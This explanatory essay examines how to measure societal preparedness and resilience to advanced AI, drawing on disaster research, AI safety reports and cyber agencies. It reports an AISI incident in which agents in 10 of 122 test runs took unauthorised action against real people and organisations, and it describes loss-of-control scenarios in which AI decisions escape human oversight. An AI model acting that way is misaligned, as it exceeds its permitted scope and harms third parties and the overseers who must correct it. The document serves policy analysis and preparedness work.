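# Measuring how prepared and resilient societies are for advanced AI

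## What preparedness and resilience mean, and who needs them measured

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and whatever people build on them. Governments, parliaments and the companies that develop these systems want to know how well a country would cope if such a system caused serious harm or helped someone cause it. Measuring preparedness and resilience is an attempt to find out, as far as possible before the harm occurs. The methods come mostly from disaster planning, public health and critical infrastructure protection.

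Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to attack every hospital network in a country. The agents find computers that nobody has updated, break in, and lock the patient records with ransomware, software that scrambles files until the victim pays. Within two days, forty hospitals have lost access to their records, laboratory results and appointment systems. The same attack could do much more damage in one country than in another, and the terms below help describe why.

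*Preparedness* covers the plans, people, powers and supplies that a country put in place before the attack, such as backups that the agents cannot reach, staff who know how to run a ward using paper records, and a legal power to move patients and nurses between hospitals.

*Resilience* is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. The four verbs come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Secure logins that keep the agents out count as resistance. A hospital absorbs the shock if its emergency department stays open, recovers when it restores its records, and adapts if it replaces the machines that let the attackers in. The review's glossary leaves out "resist", and by that narrower definition a country that blocks every attack has shown nothing about its resilience. The wider definition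 suits AI better because many of the protections a government can buy work before the shock.

Preparedness and resilience do not always go together. One hospital may have backups that nobody has ever tried to restore, while another with little planning may get through a disruption because its nurses improvise well.

Three further terms help explain why one country suffers more than another, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies all three to AI. *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as hospital wards that were already full or a health service that runs on old software. *Coping capacity* is what a society can use to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency response teams and spare beds. *Adaptive capacity* means the policies and investments that reduce the harm from later shocks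 over years, such as training more security specialists. The categories overlap, and it is easy to count the same ward twice, once under vulnerability (too few beds) and once under coping capacity (spare beds).

### The shocks at issue

Five kinds of shock come up repeatedly: cyberattack, biological attack, fraud and deception, sudden job loss, and AI systems acting outside human control. The evidence that each is coming or already here varies widely.

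Cyberattack is the best documented. Hackers, with growing help from AI, attack health care more than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, published on a site of the Council on Foreign Relations. An October 2026 CBS News headline read *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, but a link to AI could mean that AI did much or little of the work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026), an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, gives a better idea of AI's share in a single case. It describes a ransomware operation run partly by a human operator and partly by an AI agent working in a loop, the first of its kind that his team had investigated. The hospital example above involves somewhat more automation than that case.

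The worry about biological attack is based on what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals already use AI to make fraud more convincing. Job loss differs from the other threats because it may happen gradually across many occupations, without an obvious shock on any particular day.

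There is now at least a small real example of AI acting outside human control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, on the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 states that in 10 of those runs, an agent took action that nobody had authorised against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident, which fell well short of what researchers mean by *loss of control*, where AI systems escape anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

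### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about how a country would cope comes from what it has, how it performs in tests, and what happened to it in real shocks.

It is easiest to measure what a country has. A health ministry can count its plans, security staff and doses of antibiotics, repeat the count next year, and compare the totals with a neighbour's. But the count doesn't show whether the backups work, whether the antibiotics have expired or whether anyone has read the plans. Activity figures have a similar weakness. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots with advanced AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses across government systems. This improved security, but the figure would be far more useful alongside an estimate of how many weaknesses remain.

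Tests measure performance more directly than inventories do. A hospital that switches off its records system and restores it from backup learns how long recovery takes, which an inventory can't show. Tests can also reveal that two sound plans rely on the same twelve people. But the results are specific to the scenario the organisers chose, and to staff who know that no patient will die if they make a mistake. A country that tests one hospital's recovery learns little about how forty hospitals would recover at once if they all needed the same contractor.

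Real shocks are the only direct evidence of resilience, and they reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues use this case to show how weakness in one service spreads to another. An assessor who had inspected only the airports beforehand would have missed the problem.

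Real shocks are an imperfect test of resilience, partly because they are few and differ in severity, so a country that did well may simply have had an easier one. Their results also need careful interpretation. AISI contained its runaway agents within roughly an hour of discovering them. That figure is useful and one of the few of its kind, but it covers only the response and leaves out how long the agents had been active before the security team noticed odd data transfers. It also comes from a specialist institute monitoring its own systems, and there is no reason to expect a district hospital to respond as quickly.

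### Who uses the results

Governments need the results to set budgets. A finance ministry with a fixed sum can buy offline backups for hospitals, screening of DNA orders, or retraining for clerical workers, but without measuring where the country is weakest, it will tend to spend the money on whatever went wrong most recently. Ministers also make promises that only a measurement could test. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted the country to become "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence". Testing that would require measuring other countries too. The government also announced that it was starting work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up for.

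AISI's Societal Resilience Team is meant to supply some of the evidence for such decisions by monitoring how people deploy advanced AI and giving the UK government risk assessments. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out the team's plan to map where people use AI, including unapproved uses, study which groups and systems are most at risk, build ways to track those risks over time, and stress-test possible remedies to see which work in practice. The team began with overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. Only fraud and crime closely matches any of the five shocks above. AISI chose these problems partly because it could feasibly track them, a criterion that tends to favor harms that already produce data and leave rare, sudden disasters to others.

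Parliaments want the results so they can judge whether a government has done what it said. The department that wrote the plan is usually also their main source of information about it. In Britain, the government is considering whether to strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control, and says it will work through the details with parliamentarians. Members who vote on a stronger bill will eventually want to know whether it had any effect.

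Developers are the least obvious users of these measurements. They test what a model can do before releasing it, but Gandhi and colleagues argue that developers' risk assessments rely too heavily on those tests, because the harm also depends on where the model ends up. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is less dangerous to a country whose hospitals install fixes within days than to one whose hospitals take a year. A developer who knew how countries differed could delay a release, strengthen the safeguards, or give defenders access first. This is less useful for a worldwide release, because a model on the internet reaches badly defended countries as easily as well-defended ones, so the developer has to consider the weakest. Companies may also be assessed themselves. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) uses the same three categories to assess what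 firms contribute.

### The state of knowledge in 2026

Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, called current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Some measures are fairly mature, such as procedures for responding to a cyberattack. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Their examples, which they take mostly from older threats that had nothing to do with AI, give a good idea of what there is to measure:

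| Shock | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Two-step logins; regular searches for weaknesses | Isolating infected systems while backups run vital services | Rebuilding from offline backups | Incentives for better security; incident reporting |
| Biological attack | Screening of DNA orders; customer checks | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Stronger international rules |
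| Deception with synthetic media | Media literacy; labels on AI-made content | Real-time detection | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability |
| Job loss | Monitoring which occupations are at risk | Unemployment insurance; training partnerships | Reskilling programmes | Lifelong learning |
| Any AI failure | Outside audits before deployment | A human who can keep vital functions going | Incident response protocols | Insurance; new standards |

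The table has no row for loss of control, and the general entries at the bottom come closest to covering it. For most of the measures in the table, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI-enabled harm. According to the review, this is because researchers know too little about which risks are most likely or most serious, and few have evaluated the remedies. What works also varies with a country's language, wealth and institutions, so a measure that works in one place may not work in another.

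Money is part of the explanation, because resilience benefits everyone a little and so nobody in particular has much reason to pay for it. AISI's grants for work on safeguarding societal systems totalled at most £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers a range of causes, including technical work on AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024.

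The second document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), is a research agenda with a more urgent tone. It reports the conclusions of a meeting in Singapore that May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risk, building safe systems, and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar, arguing that misuse and malfunctions have grown so much that prevention alone is clearly not enough. A large part of its case concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and nobody can recall once the weights are public. It estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

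Its chapter on resilience lists goals: preparing for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, shifting the balance from attackers toward defenders, reporting incidents, teaching the public to recognise scams and propaganda, and helping institutions recover from disruption. The list can guide research, but it does not define how much preparation would be enough for a country. Casper and Mindermann also observe that building resilience takes repeated practice, but there are few chances to practise. They want governments and companies to treat the present wave of AI-enabled cyber threats as practice for the next wave. This seems right for cyberattacks but much less helpful for an engineered pandemic.

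### What is left after the costs

Most arguments for resilience are about safety, but *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, makes an economic case that should interest even a finance ministry unconcerned with safety. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. Putting AI agents into such systems should then produce a steady run of incidents. If so, AI brings a country continuing costs as well as benefits, and its value to that country is the difference, added up over the years.

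Jackson describes four futures in which the benefits of advanced AI are always large and only the costs vary, from occasional small incidents to damage that far exceeds the gains. For the two middle futures, he compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up that gets it later but has 5% lower costs because it is more resilient. The runner-up ends up better off in both.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, incidents cost the leader 90 a year, and the runner-up starts five years later with incident costs 5% lower. The leader nets 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so the runner-up's total gain overtakes the leader's about sixteen years after the leader began. If incidents cost the leader 102, the leader loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. If they cost the leader only 10, the leader nets 90 and the runner-up 90.5, and catching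 up takes about nine hundred years.

The argument is therefore strong when the costs of AI come close to its benefits, and very weak otherwise. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in his mildest scenario. The 5% must also be what remains after paying for the resilience measures. The scenarios leave out who within a country receives the benefits and who bears the costs, which may matter most to people who are harmed, such as the patients in the forty hospitals. Jackson presents his figures as notional. To know which of his scenarios a real country is heading for, its government would need to estimate how much AI incidents will cost and how much of that cost preparation would remove.

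## Why resilience is hard to measure before a shock

Governments want to know before an attack how much harm their preparations would prevent, but the surest way to find out is to wait for one and measure the damage. Researchers who study floods, storms and blackouts have wanted to measure resilience in advance for decades. Their work shows that this is hard, and they still disagree even about what kind of thing resilience is.

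### Capacity, process or outcome

Some researchers define resilience as a capacity, which a town has even when there is no disaster. Others define it as a continual process of learning and reorganising, or as an outcome, so that a town is resilient if it came through a shock well. *A Critical Review of Social Resilience Properties and Pathways in Disaster Management* (Saja, Teo and colleagues, 2021) started from more than 12,000 articles and identified ten definitions of *social resilience*, the part of resilience that lies in people and their relationships. Six of them describe an ability of communities or organisations. An earlier review of 80 definitions found a similar split, according to Continuity Insights, a trade publication.

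Whether resilience is defined as a capacity, a process or an outcome determines when it can be measured. Outcomes exist only after a shock, while processes can be observed beforehand, but only by following people over time, which assessors rarely do. Saja, Goonetilleke and colleagues (2019), in *A critical review of social resilience assessment frameworks in disaster management*, found that existing frameworks leave out many of the key process indicators because they keep changing and are hard to quantify. Copeland, Comes and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring social resilience*, make the same criticism of a well-known core list of about twenty indicators, only one of which (whether residents feel they belong) captures anything dynamic. Most assessments therefore measure capacity, largely by default.

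Copeland and colleagues also describe a deeper disagreement about whether a resilient community returns to what it was or becomes something else. A hospital that has lost its records clearly aims to return to normal, but a town whose clerical jobs have gone to AI may be unable to. Indicators based on the town's old way of life would make a successful change look like a failure. Whether a community seems resilient also depends on which residents the assessor counts. New Orleans became famous for its resilience after Hurricane Katrina, but the Lower Ninth Ward, the poor, historically Black neighbourhood that the flood hit hardest, was slow to recover.

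For AI, it seems most sensible to treat resilience as a capacity and outcomes as evidence about it. A finance ministry can pay for a capacity in advance, but the outcomes that would show whether it works come late, if at all.

### Measuring stand-ins

In 2005 a snowstorm wrecked power lines in the Münsterland, a largely rural part of north-western Germany. Up to 250,000 people lost electricity, some for six days. Copeland and colleagues checked what the usual indicators would have shown for the two worst-hit districts, Borken and Steinfurt. The districts had 593 and 717 firefighters per 100,000 inhabitants, against 1,299 for Germany as a whole, so an assessor would have given them a lower score. Residents had also made very few emergency preparations at home. Yet nobody died or suffered a major injury. Neighbours shared food, candles and batteries, relief organisations handed out hot meals,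 and in some places supermarkets opened on a Sunday.

The number of firefighters had little to do with what helped people cope in this case, although the districts might have coped even better with twice as many. Other indicators, such as the poverty rate, were slightly in the districts' favour. Similarly, a community of Vietnamese immigrants in New Orleans recovered remarkably quickly after Katrina, even though it had done worse than other groups before the storm on several standard indicators, including economic health and contact with people outside the group.

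Assessors use stand-ins like these because resilience can be observed only under stress and because direct measures take a lot of resources. *An inclusive and adaptive framework for measuring social resilience to disasters*, which proposes 46 indicators of its own, gives the second reason to explain why people rely on existing data.

The best way to measure resilience before a shock is to create some stress on purpose, as a hospital does when it switches off its own records system. How much the hospital learns when such a test goes well is an open question.

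### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a hospital has an unknown chance *p* of failing each recovery test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, if it passes all *n*, a value of *p* remains plausible as long as (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05.

A hospital that passes ten tests in a row could still have a true failure rate, *p*, as high as 26%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten passes are too few to rule out a rate that high at the 95% confidence level, but they don't mean the true rate is near 26%.

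| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Few hospitals will run 59 recovery tests, and even 59 would be weaker evidence than the table implies, because real tests are not independent. For example, sixty hospitals might each run one test but share six backup contractors, with ten hospitals to each. If recovery depends entirely on the contractor, hospitals with the same contractor pass or fail together. Sixty passes then provide only as much evidence as six independent passes, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from just under 5% to 39%. Repeated tests at one hospital are not independent either, because the same people use the same software in much the same scenario.

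A second problem would remain even with more tests. The *p* in the formula is the failure rate under test conditions, and the failure rate in a real attack could be much higher. Managers schedule a test for a quiet Tuesday, while attackers can choose a holiday weekend and the worst-defended building.

A failed test is far more informative than a passed one, because it proves that the system can fail and usually shows how. Someone with money for one more test should therefore make it harsh enough to break something.

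### Too few shocks to learn from

With enough real disasters, researchers could test each stand-in measure of resilience against what happened instead of guessing which ones matter. American storms and floods come closest to providing enough cases. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) checked five prominent indices that score places for resilience or vulnerability against more than 67,000 county-events (one disaster in one county) across ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether better scores went with less property damage, after accounting for the amount of property exposed, the severity of the event and how often disasters struck the county. They ran similar tests for deaths and official disaster declarations.

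Four of the five indices behaved as expected on damage. On the fifth, the widely cited Baseline Resilience Index for Communities, counties that scored as more resilient suffered more damage. Three indices behaved as expected on deaths, and fewer still on disaster declarations. The indices also did not agree well with one another. Two that were designed to measure resilience had a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

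Damage and deaths mostly reflect a shock's initial impact and are poor measures of recovery. To capture recovery, *Selecting longitudinal community outcomes for resilience indicator validation* (Gu, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) developed a measure of how communities fare over time. *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* (Gu, Dillard and Gerst, December 2025), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then tested several common frameworks on 1,716 counties that had been through a declared disaster, tracking population, employment and life expectancy before and after. The more elaborate frameworks did not reliably do better. This should worry anyone planning an AI resilience index with many layers of indicators, but it is encouraging for a country that can only afford a simple one.

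There have been nowhere near 67,000 AI shocks to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues note that sparse data on past shocks makes it hard to decide how to weight each indicator, and they did not attempt an overall score when they tried out their framework on Australia. They also could not say whether Australia's results were good enough, because nobody has defined adequate resilience to AI.

*A Review of Community Resilience Indicators Using a Systems Measurement Framework*, written for NIST in 2024 by Gerst, Dillard and colleagues, found two problems with choosing indicators because other frameworks use them. Frameworks that share an indicator may disagree about what it measures, and even where they agree, the evidence behind it may be poor. If they all took the indicator from the same weak source, their agreement adds no evidence for it.

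Comparable past shocks are a better substitute. A hospital ward that loses its records switches to paper in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the ransomware, so past attacks are useful evidence about absorbing an attack and recovering from it. They are weaker evidence about resisting one, because an AI attacker may be faster or strike many more places at once. COVID-19 tested existing preparedness scores in a real pandemic, though with a natural virus.

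Expert judgment can fill some of the remaining gaps if someone collects it properly, for example by asking experts separately, recording their reasons and testing them on questions with known answers. Gerst, Dillard and Loerzel (2025), in *Methodological recommendations for content validation of community resilience indicators*, found that the vast majority of frameworks rely heavily on published literature without structured expert judgment to balance it. Experts have not lived through a large AI-enabled attack either. Their forecasts are most useful when they include a range and a date.

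### Scores that go out of date

The date of a resilience measurement matters because a score can become misleading as threats change, even if the organisation it describes does not. A hospital group might score well in spring because it installs security fixes within two weeks. That is fast enough when criminals need a month to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, but far too slow once an AI agent can do it in a day.

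In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute has built for testing hacking ability, and the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The agency recommended the same measures as before but wanted people to take them faster.

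Forecasts of the threat also go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one, so a government planning on the November figure would have badly underestimated AI hacking ability by the next autumn. Two new models then beat both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure them. A later version of one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, an advance that an assessor watching only for new product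 names would have missed.

Disaster research offers little help with measuring resilience before a shock. Only 22% of the frameworks for coastal communities that Almutairi and Mourshed (2020) reviewed considered future risks, even though the climate is changing.

One reply is to tie reassessment to events instead of the calendar. New York's financial regulator did this in May 2026, when it wrote to the banks and insurers it supervises. It made no new rules but told firms to check whether their existing security programmes were still adequate, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the regulator named the launch of powerful AI models as the kind of development that can require a fresh risk assessment. The next month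 the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Nobody can reassess a whole country every time a company releases a model, so it helps to record the underlying quantities as well as the score. If an assessment records that organizations install security fixes in 14 days, that figure still holds after a new model comes out, and anyone can compare it with the new speed of attack. A cyber readiness score of 7 out of 10 can't be updated without redoing the assessment.

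### Disasters that never happen

In the late 1990s, governments and companies paid programmers to repair software that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Very little broke on 1 January, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was always small. Successful prevention is usually hard to distinguish from a threat that was never serious. A DNA supplier that turns away a suspicious customer, for example, may never find out whether that customer was planning an attack or was a student with a legitimate order.

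The same problem affects the data. Bakkensen and colleagues included only events with some property damage in their damage analysis, which is reasonable for the statistical model they used. But this leaves out the best-protected counties, where flood defences prevented all damage, and those cases could show which protections work.

Near misses provide some evidence of resilience before a shock. An attack that got through the first login and stopped at the second shows that the second login was worth having. AISI could say exactly how many of its runs had produced runaway agents only because it had started every run itself, whereas a health ministry doesn't know how many attacks its hospitals faced. If reported near misses double in a year, attackers may have become more active, or hospitals may have become better at noticing attacks or more willing to report them. The ministry can interpret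 the increase more easily if it also tracks how hard hospitals are looking for attacks, for instance by counting how many have overnight monitoring.

Comparison groups are better still, where a government can arrange them. If it can't afford offline backups for every hospital in the first year, it can choose half of them by lottery to get backups first, then compare how the two halves fare. This works for common attacks, which will hit some hospitals in both halves within a year or two, but not for a rare catastrophe.

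### Parts that pass alone and fail together

During the Münsterland blackout, the distribution of emergency generators went mostly smoothly, but some stood unused in the city of Ochtrup because of communication problems between the people who had them and the people who needed them. An inventory would have shown enough generators, but inventories seldom record how well these groups are connected. More generally, Gerst and colleagues describe resilience as an emergent property of a whole system that nobody can measure directly.

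Assessing organizations one at a time can miss weaknesses they share. Suppose two hospitals each have a 10% chance of losing their records in an attack, and each is the other's fallback. If their failures are unrelated, both lose their records 1% of the time. If they run the same software with the same flaw, the figure is close to 10%, and the fallback gives almost no protection. An assessor who visits them separately would give them the same marks in either case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide in one day. A checklist would have counted reputable security software as a strength for many of the businesses affected. Bank supervisors also worry about this problem, which they call correlated failure.

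AI could make shared dependence worse, since an agent that finds one flaw can try to exploit it everywhere at once, and hospitals, banks and utilities may come to rely on the same few models. Assessors can look for shared dependence by following a service instead of an institution. They pick a service, such as emergency care for a stroke, trace everything it depends on from the phone call to the scan, and mark each supplier that appears more than once. The organisations along the chain then test it together. This costs more than visiting each organisation, and the map goes out of date as contracts change, but it can show, for example, that one contractor has promised emergency support to forty hospitals that could all need it on the same day.

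### Chasing the score

Measurement also changes what people do. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) warns that measuring leads people to manage "what is easy to measure rather than important goals". The general version is often called Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Scores on resilience indices can often be raised without improving resilience. Two of the five American indices count the share of the population covered by a hazard mitigation plan, so a county can raise its score by adopting a plan it never uses. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of people with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough proxy for how many cyber security professionals a country has. That may be reasonable while nothing depends on the number, but a government that wanted a better ranking could have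 every student open an account.

Choosing the indicators is another way to improve a score. Copeland and colleagues remark that, from the dozens of indicators in one international standard for cities, they could probably have picked a set that made the Münsterland districts look better than the German average. They did not report anyone actually doing this. Regions can also have an incentive to look weak, where a ministry sends money to the places with the worst scores.

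Copeland and colleagues suggest measuring the service people receive instead of the means of providing it, for example whether people can still get from A to B rather than the state of the roads. For the hospitals, that would mean counting the emergency patients doctors treated on time while the records were down, rather than the backup servers each hospital owns. This measure is harder to fake, though a manager can still choose an easy day for the test. Surprise tests prevent that, and an assessor can also change some of the indicators each year without announcing them. But changing the indicators makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's, which is often the comparison parliament asked for.

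## Choosing the threat, the service and the standard

Some of these problems are easier to manage if the assessor chooses a threat, a service and a *standard* (the level of performance that counts as good enough) before collecting any data. A country's resilience depends on all three. Its hospitals might keep treating patients through a ransomware attack but not through an epidemic, and how well they did depends on how many patients they ought to have treated. AI adds a deadline, because abilities that only a few leading companies can offer today will probably be much more widely available within months.

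### From a capability to a harm

"A cyberattack using AI" is too vague a threat to measure preparedness against. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes such threats more specific by dividing the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write spear phishing messages, which are emails that trick particular employees into giving away access. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into a company's sensitive files. The wider impact might be lost lives, if the company makes weapons and a hostile state buys the files and copies a weapon.

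Society can step in before each stage. Bernardi and colleagues concentrate on the last three, where the remedies don't depend on controlling the AI itself, and call them avoidance, defence and remedy. For the attack on forty hospitals, the chain might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that is good at finding software flaws | The company limits that skill |
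| Diffusion | Criminals get hold of the model or one like it | The company widens access gradually |
| Use | Criminals send agents to attack hospitals | Avoidance: a credible threat of prosecution; fewer staff contact details online |
| Initial harm | The agents get in and lock the records | Defence: staff training; very few people with access to sensitive systems |
| Impact | Hospitals cancel operations and patients die | Remedy: spare systems; rapid repair plans |

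Bernardi and colleagues advise assessors to start with any one use, harm or impact and then fill in the rest. Someone worried about hospitals could start with the harm, "hospitals lose access to their records", and work backwards to its possible causes (a phishing email, a bribed employee, a flaw in a contractor's software) and forwards to its consequences.

A made-up example shows why it is worth measuring more than one stage. Criminals try to break into a country's hospitals 200 times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success closes wards for a total of 40 days. The yearly loss is 200 × 0.05 × 40 = 400 ward-days. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss rises to 1,600. The country could get back to 400 by halving both the success rate and the damage from each break-in, which may well be easier than a fourfold improvement in either. This calculation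 is simplified. Better logins mostly keep out amateurs, so the attacks that still succeed might do more damage on average.

A chain is also only a hypothesis. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how likely their examples are, and they point out that there are several equally valid ways to divide the same events into stages. Two competent assessors could therefore write different chains for one threat and end up with different indicators. That is a good reason to publish the chain with the results, so that critics can object to a particular link. Gandhi and colleagues also want the choice of indicators to begin with hypothesised chains. If an indicator doesn't relate to any link, the assessor can probably drop it.

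The method fits attacks better than it fits loss of control. In Bernardi and colleagues' version of that threat, nobody intends any harm. Companies, governments and armies hand more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. No obvious event would mark that point, so the assessor has to define it, perhaps as when officials can no longer overturn a decision before it takes effect.

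### The service and what it depends on

Emergency care is a better choice of service than "the health system", because someone can check on any given day whether people are getting it. After choosing, the assessor traces what the service depends on, as in the earlier example of stroke care.

AI complicates these maps because the dependence runs in both directions. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper on American critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications.

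Loops like this can make recovery much harder. In the Texas power crisis of 2021, extreme cold hit gas supplies and electricity generation at once, and each needed the other. In future, a grid operator that can't balance supply without an AI tool might be unable to restart the grid, because the tool's data centre would need power from that same grid. A useful map therefore marks which items can start up on their own.

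Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in when something goes wrong. A list of suppliers would not show this loss of human backup. Two hospitals might use the same AI tool to read brain scans, but in one the radiologists still read some scans themselves every day, while the other has let its radiologists go. Without the tool, the first could keep working for a week, though more slowly, while the second would be in trouble within the hour. For each dependency, the assessor should record how long the service can continue without it and who would take over.

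How much a failure matters also varies by service. Pendleton and colleagues write that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility might cut off the power or the water. The general point holds, although an AI failure at a bank could also be a serious emergency if, for example, it froze a million accounts on payday.

They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats since. They want governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply built in that changing course becomes too expensive. The best time to map a service is probably before it adopts an AI tool, while the people who know how to do the job without the tool still work there.

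A map of what a service depends on can grow indefinitely. The Marconi Society's *The Future of Resilience in the Age of AI* describes a mapping exercise, "Life of a Packet", that found multiple hidden layers of infrastructure behind even a simple online interaction. AI adds more layers, such as the company that provides the model. One sensible rule is to stop at anything the service can do without for longer than the repair would take. PCAST, the council that advises the US president on science and technology, recommended a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to find strengths and weaknesses in the whole country's infrastructure. The observatory would need very good security, because a complete map of a country's weak points would also be useful to attackers.

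### How much loss is too much

The standard should come before the data. The *performance curve*, a graph that engineers use to describe how a system gets through a shock, makes it easier to see why. The curve shows the level of service, Q(t), as a percentage of normal on each day t. Before the shock it is at 100. It drops, stays low for a while, perhaps, and climbs back. The total loss is the area between 100 and the curve:

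L = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the shock until service is back to normal.

In country A, an attack cuts emergency care to 40% of normal, and care recovers steadily over 10 days. The shortfall over time forms a triangle, so the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days, equivalent to three days with no emergency care. In country B, care falls only to 70%, but recovery takes 30 days. The loss is ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 percentage-point-days, equivalent to four and a half days.

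| Possible standard | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 50% of normal | Fails (40%) | Passes (70%) |
| At least 60% after three days | Fails (58%) | Passes (73%) |
| Back to normal within 14 days | Passes (10 days) | Fails (30 days) |
| Total loss of no more than 400 | Passes (300) | Fails (450) |

Each country could truthfully claim to have the more resilient hospitals, depending on the standard used. An assessor who chooses the standard after seeing the curves is therefore in effect choosing which country is rated more resilient.

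The area treats every lost percentage point alike, which is often wrong. When emergency care falls below half of normal, ambulances may have nowhere to go. Country A spends its first 40 hours below 50%, but only about 8 percentage-point-days of its loss lie below that line. Each of those would have to count 19 times as much as the others for A to come out as badly as B. That weighting would be absurd for routine check-ups but might be about right for heart attacks.

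The curve has other limitations. A national figure of 70% could mean that every region is at 70%, or that nearly a third of the country has no emergency care. Some cancelled treatment is only delayed, and hospitals provide it later by running above 100% for a while. If a town permanently loses its clerical jobs, the curve never returns to 100%, so the loss keeps growing until the assessor chooses a date to stop counting. A return to 100% only restores the earlier level of service, which may have been poor.

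PCAST called for performance goals that define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for services people rely on every day. Some financial regulators already make banks set limits on how much disruption is tolerable. A usable standard for hospitals might be that, by the third day after an attack locks the records of forty hospitals at once, emergency departments in every region treat at least 80% of their usual number of urgent patients. This specifies the service, the shock, the level and the deadline, and a hospital can clearly fail it. Without such a standard, an assessor can collect a lot of data and still not know whether the results are good, as Gandhi and colleagues found with Australia.

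Whether the figure should be 80% or 95% is a political question, because meeting the higher figure would save more lives but cost more money. Ministers should decide it in public. If the department under assessment sets the figure alone, it will be tempted to choose one it already meets.

### How long there is to prepare

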